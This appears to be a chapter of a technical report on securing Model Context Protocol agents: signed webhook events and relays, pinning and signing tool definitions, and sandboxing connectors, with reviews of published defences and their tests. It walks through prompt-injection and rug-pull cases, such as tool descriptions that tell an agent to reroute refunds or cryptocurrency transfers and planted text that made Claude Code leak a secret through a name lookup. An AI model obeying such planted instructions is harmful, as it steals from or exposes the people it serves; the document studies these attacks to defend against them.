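
### The MCP Events design

According to Model Context Protocol's *subscriptions*, part of the Python kit's documentation, notifications in MCP's core protocol signal only that something, such as the list of tools, has changed. The client then fetches the new version if it needs it. Model Context Protocol set up its Tasks and Events Working Group partly to define how a server should contact a client when new data arrives.

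The group's draft offers three ways to receive events. A client can poll the server at intervals, keep a connection open so the server can push events through it, or choose an address where the server sends each event, which is called webhook delivery. When a client polls a remote server or opens a stream to it, HTTPS proves the server's identity, and the client needs no public address. Webhook delivery needs signatures because it requires a public address, where strangers could post events.

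Smithery has implemented the webhook part of the draft. Suppose, for example, that the shop uses Smithery to subscribe to new tickets through its ticket connector.

1. The host gets a list of the events the connector offers. Each entry describes the parameters that a subscriber must supply and the data that an event will contain.
2. The host subscribes and supplies its webhook address and a secret. Smithery passes both to the connector unchanged.
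3. The connector uses the credentials for the shop's help-desk account to register for new tickets there. It returns a subscription identifier and a deadline for renewal.
4. When a customer writes in, the connector sends the event directly to the host, with a Standard Webhooks tag computed from the secret.
5. The host renews the subscription before each deadline. If it doesn't, the connector lets the subscription expire and cancels its registration at the help desk.

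Smithery doesn't deliver events, but it handles the secret during setup, so an intruder there who copied the secret could forge events for the host. The design keeps the content of tickets away from Smithery but still requires trusting it.

#### Why each subscription has its own secret

Subscriptions with different parameters or addresses count as separate. In Smithery's example, a user who wants to watch two workspaces in Notion, a note-taking service, has to subscribe twice. Events from both subscriptions can go to the same address, where the receiver tells them apart by a subscription identifier in a header.

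Standard Webhooks tags don't cover that header. If the two subscriptions had the same secret, someone who intercepted an event could change the header and make the event appear to belong to the other subscription. With separate secrets, the receiver would check the altered event against the wrong secret and reject it. A client can supply any secret, so its developer has to make sure each one is new.

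Smithery uses the user, event type, parameters and address to identify which subscription to cancel. The connector does not accept the subscription identifier for cancellation, so a stranger who finds one in a log can't use it alone to stop the shop's events.

#### Expiry and missed events

Mandatory expiry stops deliveries to hosts that have disappeared. Without it, a connector could keep sending customers' messages to an address that the shop has given up and someone else has registered.

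Expiry doesn't necessarily end the damage from a stolen secret. The host can keep renewing with the same secret indefinitely, and even after the subscription lapses, a thief can still post events to the host if the host hasn't deleted the secret. A host that supplies a new secret at each renewal limits the use of a stolen one to a single subscription period. While the host switches secrets, the draft recommends that the connector briefly sign each event with both the old and new ones, so that no genuine event fails verification.

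Smithery omits the part of the draft that lets a client resume from an earlier position and collect the events it missed. A new Smithery subscription starts with the next event, so the shop could miss tickets if its subscription lapsed overnight. Smithery also omits the draft's options for public-key signing by servers and for verifying the receiving address.

### The status of SEP-3415

MCP makes changes through numbered proposals called SEPs. An earlier charter of the working group listed the Events proposal as "Ideating", with a target of the end of April. The group's specification is now SEP-3415, the Events Extension, which MCP's index of proposals lists as Final, with a date of 5 October 2026. Smithery built its version while the proposal was still a draft, so the final text may differ from some of the details above.

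"Final" is the status of the proposal, and the extension has a separate stage. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* lists Events as an official extension and says extensions move from Experimental to Beta, then either to Stable or into the core protocol. An extension normally enters Beta through one proposal, after its developers have built it in at least one official software kit. To become Stable, it needs a second proposal, a test that implementations can run, and a client and server that work together and were built by independent developers.

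If Events took the usual route, SEP-3415 moved it into Beta, where its maintainers should avoid changes that break existing software but may still make them. Software kits don't have to support Events, and in those that do, a developer has to switch it on. The next version of the core protocol is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

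A shop that needs webhooks before the extension is stable can use the help desk's own signing scheme or an early implementation such as Smithery's, though Smithery still describes its triggers as a preview that may change without notice.

### What a valid tag leaves open

An attacker who takes over the help desk can send the shop any event he likes, and the help desk's software will sign it. Even with only one employee's password, he could mark a hundred orders as returned, and each change would produce a validly signed event. The host can't tell these events from legitimate ones, so the shop has to rely on limits that don't depend on the sender, such as the adapter's cap of $500 an hour.

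A stolen secret has much the same effect but is simpler to remedy, because the thief can no longer sign anything once the shop and the help desk replace it. Replacing the secret doesn't help while an intruder controls the help desk, because he can sign with the new one too.

A valid tag also doesn't make an event's text safe for a model to read. If a customer writes in a ticket that the shop now refunds ten orders at once, the help desk correctly signs the event containing that sentence. Model Context Protocol describes a similar limit in a proposed extension for transferring files. A file that matches the hash sent with it arrived intact, but a hostile server can send a harmful file with a matching hash.

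The host's developer should therefore be careful about how the agent learns that an event passed the check. Telling the model that the message is "verified" could lead it to trust the customer's words too. It is safer for ordinary code to use the signed ticket number and for the host to mark the customer's text as coming from a stranger.

### Events that pass through a relay

In the MCP Events design, the ticket connector adds the tag to a new ticket's event. The connector learned of the ticket from the help desk, but the tag proves only that the connector, or someone else with the secret, sent the event.

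Merge's *Webhooks* describes the events sent by Agent Handler, a product that connects agents to other companies' software. Four of the five kinds of event concern things that happen within Agent Handler, such as the approval of an employee's request to use a tool, so Merge's signature shows where they originated. The fifth kind forwards webhooks from services such as Slack, Jira and GitHub. Merge signs these too, but the signature confirms only that the event came from Agent Handler. The receiver has to trust Merge that the original came from GitHub, for example.

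A relay can make a forgery more convincing if it signs messages without verifying them. Suppose the ticket connector receives the help desk's webhooks at its own public address and doesn't check their signatures. An attacker posts a made-up return there, and the connector signs it with the shop's secret and forwards it to the host. The host's checks work correctly and find a valid tag, a current time and a new identifier, so the agent starts on a false event.

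To prevent this, the relay has to verify what it receives. One open-source example, Ecosyste.ms' *webhook-relay-mcp*, checks signatures from sources including Stripe and GitHub before it offers their events to agents. But the agent's host still can't confirm that the relay made the check or reported the event accurately.

#### Forwarding the source's signature

The relay could add its own signature and pass on the help desk's original message and signature. The host would check the relay's signature to see who delivered the event, and the help desk's to see who wrote it. If the help desk signs with a private key, a hostile relay can't invent an event or change one.

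To check an HMAC signature, the host needs the secret that the help desk signed with. If the relay registered the webhook itself, it has that secret too and can forge the help desk's signature. The shop could instead register the webhook with the help desk, using the relay's address but without giving the relay the secret. The relay would then forward messages that it couldn't verify or forge, but the owner would have to do some of the setup that the connector was supposed to do for her.

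The original signature is valid only for the original bytes, but relays often change the events they pass on. Webhook-relay-mcp, for example, rewrites events from different services in one common format. Smithery tells connector developers never to include personal data that the recipient shouldn't see, but a connector that deletes a customer's phone number from a signed message invalidates the signature. When an event needs changes, Smithery recommends filtering at the source. The help desk, for example, could leave out the phone number before it signs the message, if its settings allow that.

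If the host applied a five-minute limit to the help desk's timestamp, it would reject an event that the relay delivered after an hour of failed attempts. The host could instead apply the limit to the relay's timestamp and store the help desk's identifiers for much longer, but then a hostile relay could hold an event back and deliver it when it suited an attacker.

A relay can also drop events. If the help desk reports a return and then reports that the return was a mistake, a hostile relay might deliver only the first event. Both signatures on it would be valid. The host could detect the gap if the help desk numbered its events in order and included the numbers in the signed text.

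#### Asking the source directly

The shop may not need the original signature if it can look up the ticket. The host would treat the event only as a hint that something had changed, which is how MCP's core notifications work, and would fetch the current ticket from the help desk before acting. This works even if the help desk doesn't sign its webhooks. A forged event could cause an unnecessary lookup but couldn't change an order's status, and the agent would also see if a return had been cancelled.

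The lookup requires an extra request and a credential for reading tickets. It also returns only the ticket's current state, which may not be enough for an agent that has to know about every change. The refund adapter already looks up each ticket, so checking the return there would add little work.

The request must not go through the relay that delivered the event, because a relay that faked a return could also fake the ticket.

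## Can signatures stop a connector from being replaced or altered?

The tag on an event protects the message but not the connector that handles it next. Someone could replace the ticket connector with a fake, or its publisher could change it after the shop has approved it. The host can catch some of these changes by checking the connector's signatures and hashes.

### What there is to sign

A publisher can sign a release, which is one exact version of a package, including its code and the libraries it depends on. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the publisher signs each release with a private key and separate signed metadata identifies the current one. The host stores the publisher's public key and checks every later release against it. Storing a trusted value in advance and refusing whatever doesn't match it is called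 pinning. This works only for a local connector, because the shop never receives the code of a remote one.

A remote connector sends its tool definitions, and the publisher can sign those too. *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out that agents treat these definitions as trusted context, so they should be protected.

A third party can also sign a statement approving a server. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that admits only verified agents, tools and servers. It illustrates the idea with examples but doesn't test it against attacks. A signed approval is much stronger if it includes a hash of what the reviewer examined. Otherwise a hostile server could send the reviewer a harmless description and the shop a different one.

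### Pinning a definition

Even without a signature, the host can pin a definition by storing its hash. Suppose the shop's owner is adding the ticket connector.

1. The host fetches the list of tools. It has one entry, "read_ticket", whose description is "Returns the text of a ticket".
2. The host writes the name, description and schema in a standard form, with the fields in alphabetical order and fixed spacing, so that the same definition always produces the same bytes.
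3. The owner reads the definition and approves it. The host stores its SHA-256 hash along with the connector's address.
4. Each time the host fetches the list again, it recomputes the hash before it passes anything to the model.
5. Three weeks later the description has a second sentence, which tells the agent to send refunds to a new clearing account. The hash no longer matches, so the host withholds the tool and shows the owner what changed.

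The timing in step 4 matters because if the host compared hashes only when the agent called "read_ticket", the model would already have read the new sentence and might have misdirected a refund through the other connector. The host should also withhold any tool that wasn't on the approved list. When a description has changed, stopping calls to the tool is safer than giving the model the old description, because the server may have changed its behaviour as well.

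A host that pins only the publisher's key gets different protection from one that pins only the definition's hash.

| What happens | Only the hash pinned | Only the key pinned |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor copies the definition word for word | Accepts | Refuses |
| The publisher rewrites the description and signs it | Refuses | Accepts |
| A thief with the publisher's key does the same | Refuses | Accepts |
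| The publisher changes a remote server's code only | Accepts | Accepts |

Using both covers the first three cases, but every honest update then needs a new approval. No check on definitions catches the last case.

### What MCP requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't require hosts to do any of this, and its changelog for the July 2026 version includes no signing or pinning of tool definitions. That version does affect how a host would implement pinning, because servers must now indicate how long a client may cache the list of tools, and they send notices of changes only to clients that ask for them. A hostile server can send no notice, so the host has to check each list it fetches.

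Servers can also attach annotations to a tool, for example to declare that the tool only reads data. A blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that the specification treats these annotations as hints, which clients must distrust by default. Each client decides how much weight to give them.

The March 2025 version (copy at Glama, 2025) required hosts to get the user's consent before invoking any tool, but whether they do depends on the host's developer. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) gives the chat application NextChat as an example of a host whose code calls tools without asking for consent. Even a user who consents to a call may not have noticed that the tool's description is new.

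### ETDI: signed and versioned definitions

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, an extension to MCP that combines pinned definitions with signatures. The provider signs a definition containing the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions. Any change requires a new version and a new signature.

The client gets the provider's public key from the host application, a trusted registry or a certificate system. It verifies the signature before the user or the model sees the tool. If the signature is missing or wrong, the client can hide the tool, show a warning or block it. If the signature is valid, the client compares the definition with the one the user approved earlier:

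- If the tool is new or has a higher version number, the client asks the user to approve it.
- If the version number is the same but the content has changed, the client logs tampering and asks the user whether to approve the tool again.
- If the version number is lower, the client follows its own policy.

The second rule is lenient. The design calls versions immutable, so a changed definition under an old version number is strong evidence that something is wrong, yet one click lets it through. The third rule leaves room for a mistake. In Bhatt and colleagues' pseudocode, an older version replaces the stored approval unless a policy blocks it. A developer who copied the code without adding a policy would let an attacker bring back an old version with a known weakness.

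ETDI can also tie a definition to OAuth. An identity provider, a service that verifies accounts, issues a signed token naming the tool, its version and its scopes. Suppose version 1.0 of the ticket connector has a scope for reading tickets. If version 1.1 also creates refunds, it needs a new token with the extra scope, and the owner sees the request before she approves it. Without the new token, the client can limit the tool to the scopes she already approved.

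Bhatt and colleagues wrote code to show that the extension is feasible, but they report no tests against attacks and argue for its security only from its design. That argument is sound against impostors, who can't produce the provider's signature. It is weaker against rug pulls, where the provider may be the attacker and the user's decision is the only remaining check.

### Attested Tool-Server Admission

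A server can describe its tools accurately and still offer some that the agent shouldn't have. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) wanted the agent software Enclawed to use Google's Gmail server without giving the model every tool the server advertised, which might include one for deleting a mailbox. His design puts a gate in the host and leaves MCP's messages unchanged.

The gate relies on a clearance, a short signed document that states the highest sensitivity of data a server may handle. The signer works offline, so the signing key need not be kept on the server, where an intruder could find it.

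1. It downloads the clearance from a fixed address on the connector's site.
2. It looks up the signer among the keys the shop trusts. It refuses if the key is unknown, has expired or lacks authority to vouch for the stated level.
3. It verifies the signature.
4. It compares levels, each of which has a rank, and requires rank(server) ≥ rank(data). In the default scheme "internal" has rank 1 and "confidential" rank 2, so a connector cleared for internal data can't handle confidential tickets.
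5. If the clearance lists permitted hosts, it checks that the connector's address is among them.
6. When the agent makes a call, it repeats these checks and looks for the tool's name on the shop's list for that connector. If the name isn't there, it refuses before sending anything.

The last step is a form of least privilege and would be useful even without a signature. The host records each decision in a log where every entry includes a hash of the one before. If an intruder deletes or edits an entry, the later hashes no longer match. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log could recompute the hashes, so an outside party should keep a copy of recent ones.

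Google publishes no such clearance, so in the case that prompted the design, a signed connector package that comes with Enclawed is used instead. Enclawed also has a permissive mode that only warns when a clearance check fails. Metere proposes the scheme as an optional addition to MCP. The scheme was designed to deliver a clearance either through MCP's opening handshake, which the July 2026 version of MCP removed, or from a fixed web address, which doesn't need the handshake.

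Metere, who works for the company behind Enclawed, tested the gate by using a language model to invent tool names that might slip past the list and to forge clearances. The gate refused all 27,025 distinct names and all 14,378 forgeries, and no refused call reached the network. More attempts of the same kind add little evidence, because the gate accepts a name only if it matches exactly and the model had no key with which to sign a clearance. A smaller set of attacks, also written by a language model, was more informative because it showed that an earlier version of the gate would accept a valid clearance that an attacker had copied to another site. The check in step 5 fixes this flaw.

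None of these tests covers the rug pull on the help-desk connector. The clearance contains no tool definitions and the shop's list contains only names, so a poisoned "read_ticket" passes because its name hasn't changed. Metere assigns such changes to a separate monitor, which would record each tool's definition after admission and compare later versions with it. So the shop would also need to pin definitions.

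### Servers that change behind an unchanged description

Gaire and colleagues list server-side logic that can change among the weaknesses that attackers exploit in MCP. To address this, ETDI adds a hash of the server's API contract to the signed definition. The contract is a formal description of the operations and data formats the server accepts. If an honest provider changes the contract, the hash changes and the user has to approve again.

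This doesn't help much against a dishonest provider, who computes the hash and can leave the old one in place. Malicious code may not need a new contract anyway. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that begins to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload what it finds, while still labelled version 1.0. The tool could do this while accepting the same requests as before.

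*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) aims to check the running software instead, using remote attestation, in which a machine produces signed evidence of the software it is running. Suppose the agent wants to update a ticket, but the provider has reverted the server to an old version with a known vulnerability. The OAuth token is still valid, so an ordinary server would accept the call. Under ACLE-MCP, a verifier first examines fresh evidence about the program that will serve the call. If the evidence is acceptable, an issuer creates a capability lease, a short-lived permission for that program to perform one operation on one ticket for one client. A gate in front of the tool checks the lease just before the tool runs.

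Ding and colleagues built a prototype and attacked it. In their agent tests, neither OAuth alone nor checking the software only at connection time blocked any of six kinds of misuse. The full design blocked all six in every run and allowed all the legitimate tasks. The 95th-percentile response time for permitted calls rose 25.7%, from 12.20 to 15.34 milliseconds. In a separate test with 190 attack attempts, they removed one check at a time. Without the check on the running software, 30 attacks got through, all of which involved a compromised, substituted or mismatched program.

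The gate caught every simulated change between the check and the call when it accepted only evidence up to 50 milliseconds old, 60% when the limit was half a second, and none when it was five seconds. The exact figures probably depend on the delays in the simulation, but they show why a check made at connection time provides little assurance about a call an hour later.

The designers tested all of this on a small scale, using attacks they wrote themselves, and mostly simulated the attestation. In separate tests, they used a real login server and a virtual security chip to confirm that the parts fit together. The design does not cover prompt injection or malicious commands for starting local servers.

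It also assumes an honest provider. The provider controls the gate and decides which versions of its software are acceptable, so a provider that turns hostile can approve its own malicious version. The host may set stricter conditions, but then somebody at the shop has to know which version is safe. Leases therefore help most when an intruder replaces an honest provider's software.

### Stolen keys and routine approvals

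An attacker who steals a publisher's private key can sign a hostile release that every host with the matching public key will accept. The publisher must then get hosts to stop trusting the key. In ETDI's OAuth variant, the identity provider can revoke the tool's credentials centrally. Metere's gate rejects a key after its expiry date, but a way to cancel a stolen key sooner is still future work. For now, each operator would have to remove the key by hand and presumably restart the gate, since it locks its list of trusted keys at start-up.

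Attackers can sometimes get malicious code signed without stealing a key. Aun and colleagues cite the XZ backdoor, code hidden in a widely used compression library, as a case where the hostile releases carried the maintainer's own signature. An honest publisher may also sign a release without noticing that an attacker has replaced one of the libraries in it.

Pinned hashes limit the damage from a stolen key because they force a new approval, but people may approve updates without reading them. If a company uses ten connectors and each changes its definitions every two weeks, somebody has to answer 260 requests a year, nearly all of them harmless. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that approval has to be designed carefully to remain usable. The host could speed up reading by showing only the words and permissions that have changed. It can't safely approve wording changes automatically, because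 in a rug pull the new wording may be the attack.

Pins also protect only approved connectors. *MCPSecBench* (2025) describes a host that starts every server in its configuration file. Such a host needs to prevent other programs from adding servers to that file unnoticed.

### What a publisher's signature proves

Gaire and colleagues compare MCP with npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages, which strengthened signing and publisher checks after attackers abused their openness. For example, knowing the publisher would have exposed postmark-mcp, provided users had a reliable way to learn which key was Postmark's.

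But a publisher's genuine signature covers any hidden routine along with the rest of the code. Aun and colleagues demonstrated this with a validly signed tool that did its advertised job while leaking data. If the signature on the shop's ticket connector is valid and the key is the help desk's, the owner knows who published the code but not what it will do when it runs.

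## How does a sandbox confine a connector, and how well does it hold?

The shop's owner can limit what the ticket connector does, without knowing what is in its code, by running it in a sandbox. A layer beneath the connector then blocks any access that her policy doesn't allow, whether the code is hostile or just badly written.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't supply a sandbox. According to its security policy, a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Anyone who wants local servers to run with fewer rights has to enforce that separately. The shop can do so only for code on its own machines. The operator of a remote connector can sandbox it too, but the shop has to trust the operator's claim to have done so.

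### From system-call rules to virtual machines

A program can open a file or a network connection only by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ in how they check these requests and in whether the program shares a kernel with the rest of the machine.

#### Rules on files and system calls

Two Linux mechanisms let users without administrator rights restrict a program. Landlock limits the folders and network ports a process can use, and seccomp limits the system calls it can make. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the two in a tool for confining code that AI agents run. The shop could start its ticket connector under Sandlock.

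1. Sandlock creates a new process and holds it before it runs any of the connector's code.
2. The process applies Landlock rules to itself, which list the folders it may read or write.
3. It adds a seccomp filter. The filter rejects some system calls outright and sends others to a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox.
4. Once the supervisor is ready, the connector's code starts.
5. When the connector asks to connect to an address, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy against the policy and opens the connection itself.

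The copy in step 5 matters because the connector controls its own memory. If the supervisor approved the request and let the kernel carry it out, another part of the connector could change the address between the check and the connection.

Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and won't run on an older kernel, where it could enforce only part of the policy. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted folders and trying to connect to a host that wasn't on the list. All ten gave the result the policy required. That is good evidence that the rules work as written, but little evidence that they would stop an attacker who is trying to get round them. Wang and Zheng also exclude kernel flaws from the attacks Sandlock is meant to stop.

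#### Containers

A container gives the connector its own file tree, process list and network. The shop's saved passwords aren't in that file tree, so the connector can't open them unless somebody has shared the folder that holds them. The kernel can also cap the container's memory and processor time. Sandlock imposes similar caps by intercepting system calls, but Wang and Zheng concede that the kernel's caps are stronger against a program that tries to exhaust the machine's resources.

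Programs in an ordinary container, such as one run by Docker, still make their system calls to the machine's kernel. Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between them, which runs as a normal program and handles the container's calls. This exposes less of the machine's kernel to attack, but some software runs more slowly or not at all.

#### Kernel hooks

eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel and attach them to events such as opening a file or making a connection. An attached program can identify the process making a request and refuse the request. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a tool for confining MCP servers, uses eBPF to restrict each connector's process to a set of permitted destinations. It can also reapply the policy for every tool call, but the connector's process and memory persist between calls.

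When Aun and colleagues tested MCPGuard-Dynamic, its eBPF configurations stopped a tool that tried to leak data through a raw socket, a low-level network connection. A connector can't avoid an eBPF hook in the kernel by switching networking libraries, because every library has to go through the kernel. But in the same tests, data could still leave through a destination the policy permitted.

Loading such hooks generally requires administrator rights or a special privilege, which is why Wang and Zheng didn't use them. Hooks can enforce finer rules than a plain container does, but an attacker who takes over the kernel can switch off the hooks, the container and the Landlock rules together.

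#### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel. A connector that exploits a flaw in that kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the shop's computer, it must also exploit a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine. Wang and Zheng recommend small virtual machines over their own tool when a service runs hostile programs for many customers on the same hardware.

The table gives the start-up times that Wang and Zheng list. They report measurements only for Sandlock and Docker, so the figures for gVisor and Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, are rougher.

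| Layer | Example | Start-up time | Kernel that handles the connector's calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on files and system calls | Sandlock | About 6 ms | The machine's own |
| Container | Docker | About 300 ms | The machine's own |
| Container with a second kernel | gVisor | About 200 ms | Mostly the second kernel |
| Kernel hooks | MCPGuard-Dynamic | Not listed | The machine's own |
| Virtual machine | Firecracker | About 100 ms | A separate one |

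A third of a second hardly matters for a connector that starts once a day. It matters more if the host creates a new sandbox for every call, as Wang and Zheng suggest for MCP servers. Each tool could then have its own rules, so the tool for saving attachments could write files while the tool for reading a ticket couldn't.

Even a virtual machine doesn't protect what somebody puts inside it. If the shop copies its payment key into the ticket connector's virtual machine, the connector can read the key without breaking out.

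### The egress allowlist

Any of these layers can work with an egress allowlist. The ticket connector's list would have one entry, the help desk's API on port 443, the usual port for HTTPS.

The owner writes the entry as a name, but network traffic goes to numeric addresses. AgentBound, the sandbox that Bühler and colleagues built, looks up each permitted name when the connector starts, adds a firewall rule for each address it finds and blocks everything else. Sandlock also looks up names once and keeps the result. This defeats DNS rebinding, in which an attacker who controls a permitted name later points it at a different machine, perhaps one inside the shop's own network. However, if the help desk moves to a new address, the connector may lose its connection until somebody restarts it.

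Name lookups can leak data too. Planted instructions made Claude Code "ping" an attacker's address that had the secret in its name, so looking up the name leaked the secret. The sandbox should therefore look up the permitted names itself and refuse any other lookup.

Several sites may also share a permitted address, since hosting companies often put many customers behind one address. Wang and Zheng warn that a program allowed to reach OpenAI's API may be able to reach an attacker's service through the same address.

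To close that gap, Sandlock can send the connector's web traffic through a local proxy, which checks the method, host and path of each request. The shop could allow requests that read tickets and refuse those that change them. But HTTPS hides these details, so the connector has to trust a certificate from the sandbox before the proxy can decrypt the traffic. The proxy then sees the customers' messages and the access token, so the shop has to protect the proxy as carefully as the connector. If the shop already uses a credential broker, the broker is a good place for these rules because it already reads the requests to add the token.

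AgentBound installs the server's package from npm or PyPI inside the container before the list takes effect, so the network is still open during installation. A hostile package can include a script that runs at that point. The script couldn't read files outside the container, but it might find a token that the host had already placed in the container's environment. It would be safer to build the container without any credentials and add the token only after the network rules are in place.

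### A policy for the help-desk connector

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), which compiles a dataset of known flaws in MCP software, recommends running servers without administrator rights, limiting their file access to the working directory, and limiting their network access to what the tool needs. For the shop's ticket connector, such a policy might look like this.

| Resource | What the connector gets |
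|---|---|
| User account | One of its own, without administrator rights |
| Files it can read | Its code, its libraries and the files its programming language needs |
| Files it can write | One folder for attachments, up to 500 MB |
| All other files | Nothing |
| Environment variables | The help desk token |
| Outgoing connections | The help desk's API, port 443 |
| Web requests | Reading tickets and downloading attachments |
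| Incoming connections | None, because it talks to the host through standard input and output |
| Other programs | None |
| Memory and processes | 512 MB and four processes |

The sandbox blocks the connection if an altered connector tries to send each ticket to an outsider. If a customer gives an attachment a file name that leads outside the folder, the write fails, but the connector might still overwrite another customer's attachment inside the folder. A hostile connector also can't read the refund connector's key from the host's configuration file. The refund connector needs a separate sandbox with its own policy, because two connectors in the same sandbox could read each other's tokens.

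Attachments need care after they leave the sandbox, because if the host or the owner opens a malicious document from that folder, its code runs with the rights of whoever opened it.

The policy will sometimes be too strict. If the help desk moves its attachments to a separate storage service, for example, downloads will fail until somebody adds the new address to the policy. An owner with customers waiting may be tempted to let the connector reach any address instead. Including the blocked address in the error message would make adding it almost as quick as removing the restriction.

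### AgentBound's manifests

Few shop owners could write such a policy. AgentBound, by Bühler and colleagues, gives MCP servers something like the permissions of a phone app. The server's developer lists what the server needs in a manifest, a short file that comes with the software. The manifest uses a fixed vocabulary that covers files, the operating system, the network, devices such as cameras, and a few other resources such as location and the clipboard. Bühler and colleagues built the vocabulary by matching 16 uses of agents from research papers to Android's permissions, then trimming the result with the help of the macOS permission system.

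For the ticket connector, the manifest would need entries for reading environment variables, writing files and making outgoing connections. These entries are general, so somebody has to fill in the details before the enforcement engine applies them.

1. The host reads the manifest and asks the owner to approve a particular variable, folder and address.
2. If the host requests a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, such as use of the microphone, the engine stops the launch.
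3. The engine creates a Docker container with only the approved folder and variable in it.
4. It installs the connector, adds the firewall rules and starts the connector's code, which needs no changes.

#### Can a model write the manifest?

Existing servers came without manifests, so Bühler and colleagues tested whether language models could write them. They chose the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars in a large directory and could download 296. For each server, GPT-5 mini read the code and documentation and wrote five drafts, which GPT-5 merged into one. According to these manifests, 79.6% of the servers read environment variables, 74.1% read files and 83.1% make outgoing connections, so a sandbox that cut off the network would break most of them.

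Bühler and colleagues then sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers. About three quarters never replied. Seventeen developers accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The paper reports an accuracy of 80.9%, which matches 17 acceptances out of 21 decisions. The sample is small, and the developers who replied may not be typical.

The developers' objections were useful. One pointed out that his server only called an outside service and didn't need to read files. Another wanted access limited to the exact environment variables the server used. AgentBound does this when it prompts the owner for details.

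In a closer check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers. The generated manifests matched theirs on 96.5% of the entries, and 23 of the 29 differences were permissions that the models had left out. A missing permission makes the connector fail until somebody adds it, while an unnecessary one gives an attacker more access, so most of these mistakes didn't weaken security. The developers who replied hadn't reported any missing permissions, and the paper reports that the manifests included 100% of the permissions the servers needed. The omissions found in the hand check suggest that this figure is slightly too high.

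#### Which attacks did it stop?

Bühler and colleagues wrote one malicious server themselves and took 14 more attacks from two public collections.

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Their own server, which steals a private login key | Blocked. With only the network cut off, it read the key but couldn't send it. |
| A maps server and a weather server that switch to a hidden address | Both blocked |
| Two poisoned tool descriptions aimed at files or other system resources | Both blocked |
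| A rug pull that tries to collect access keys | Blocked |
| A prompt injection that tries to read private files through a server | Blocked |
| Two servers with flaws involving file or shell access | Both blocked |
| A server that combines several kinds of attack | Blocked in part |
| A clock server whose description redirects cryptocurrency transfers | Not blocked |
| Database commands inserted into a WeChat server's input | Not blocked |
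| Two prompt injections that affect only the model | Neither blocked |
| A server flaw that doesn't involve system resources | Not blocked |

AgentBound therefore stopped eight of the 14 public attacks completely and one in part. The clock server most resembles the shop's poisoned ticket connector. Its description contained an instruction to send transfers through an attacker's account, and the model followed it using a different server that had permission to make transfers. A tight sandbox around the clock server made no difference because that server did not make the transfers itself.

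Bühler and colleagues conclude that AgentBound stops every attack that targets system resources and exceeds the server's permissions. This is close to true by definition, since the remaining attacks stayed within the permissions. The tests are still useful because they show that the container enforced its rules against working malicious code. They don't show how well generated manifests would have confined the ten servers in the second collection, because the researchers wrote those manifests by hand during testing.

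AgentBound also confines only the servers, not the host. Many hosts have a built-in tool for reading files. If a poisoned description causes the model to use that tool, the request doesn't pass through any server's container.

#### What did it cost?

Bühler and colleagues measured how much the sandbox delayed four common operations: reading a file, writing a file, reading an environment variable and fetching a web page. It added an average of 0.6 milliseconds on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds on a Linux machine. The delay at start-up was longer, ranging from about 90 to 430 milliseconds across five servers. Since a model usually takes seconds to decide on its next call, these delays are a poor reason to leave a connector unconfined.

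Flaws in Docker may be a better reason for caution. AgentBound depends on Docker, the Linux kernel and the software that runs Python and JavaScript code, so a flaw in Docker could let a connector escape the sandbox. Bühler and colleagues suggest confining Docker itself with more kernel rules, such as those of AppArmor or SELinux.

### Tools that reach files outside their contract

A server that isn't malicious can also expose files it was never meant to touch. Anthropic's Git server, which lets agents work with version-controlled projects, had a tool, "git_add", that marks files for the project's next saved version but didn't check that those files belonged to the project. Someone who could influence what the agent passed to the tool, for instance through text the agent read, could make it mark a private login key elsewhere on the disk. A second tool, which displays the marked changes, would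 then return the key's contents to the model.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched for flaws like this in *My Credentials, Please*. They compared each tool's contract, meaning its name, description and argument schema, with what the tool could reach. They catalogued 21,097 MCP servers from nine registries and, among those they could install and start, sorted 4,806 by purpose. Of these 4,806 servers, 787 (16.4%) showed signs of file access that their stated function didn't suggest.

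Huang and colleagues treat the number as a first screen, and some of the 787 servers may not have misbehaved. A server that gives an agent a memory, for example, has to save that memory somewhere. A language model also assigned both the categories and the signs of file access, so some of those labels may be wrong.

#### Three runs for each flaw

They tested the stronger candidates by planting a fake secret outside the folder in which a tool was supposed to work.

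1. They ran the attack without a sandbox. For most candidates, it counted as successful only if the fake secret appeared in the server's answer.
2. They ran a harmless request inside the sandbox, which had to work normally.
3. They repeated the attack inside the sandbox, where the secret had to stay hidden.

150 instances, each a tool paired with a sandbox policy, passed all three tests. The policies let the server read and write in its working folder, and read but not change its own code, its libraries and the system files it needed to run. The fake secret was outside all of these. For the Git server, the sandbox let the agent add a file from the project, but the operating system refused access to the file with the secret.

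The study shows that a fairly simple policy can contain many real flaws while still letting the tool do its job. The 150 instances don't give a success rate for sandboxing, because an instance was counted only if it failed in the third run. Any case in which the sandbox let the secret out would have been excluded.

#### Why the servers' own checks failed

In 144 of the 150 attack instances, a plain file path was enough. The other six needed a document in a format the tool would accept. Thirty-eight of the 150 got past a check the server's developer had written.

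Such checks are easy to get wrong. An earlier flaw in MCP's reference server for files came from comparing only the beginning of a path. If the permitted folder were "/shop/tickets", a path in "/shop/tickets-private" would pass because it starts with the same characters. A check based only on the text of the path can also let through a link inside the permitted folder that points to a file elsewhere. The operating system instead applies its rules to the file the path leads to.

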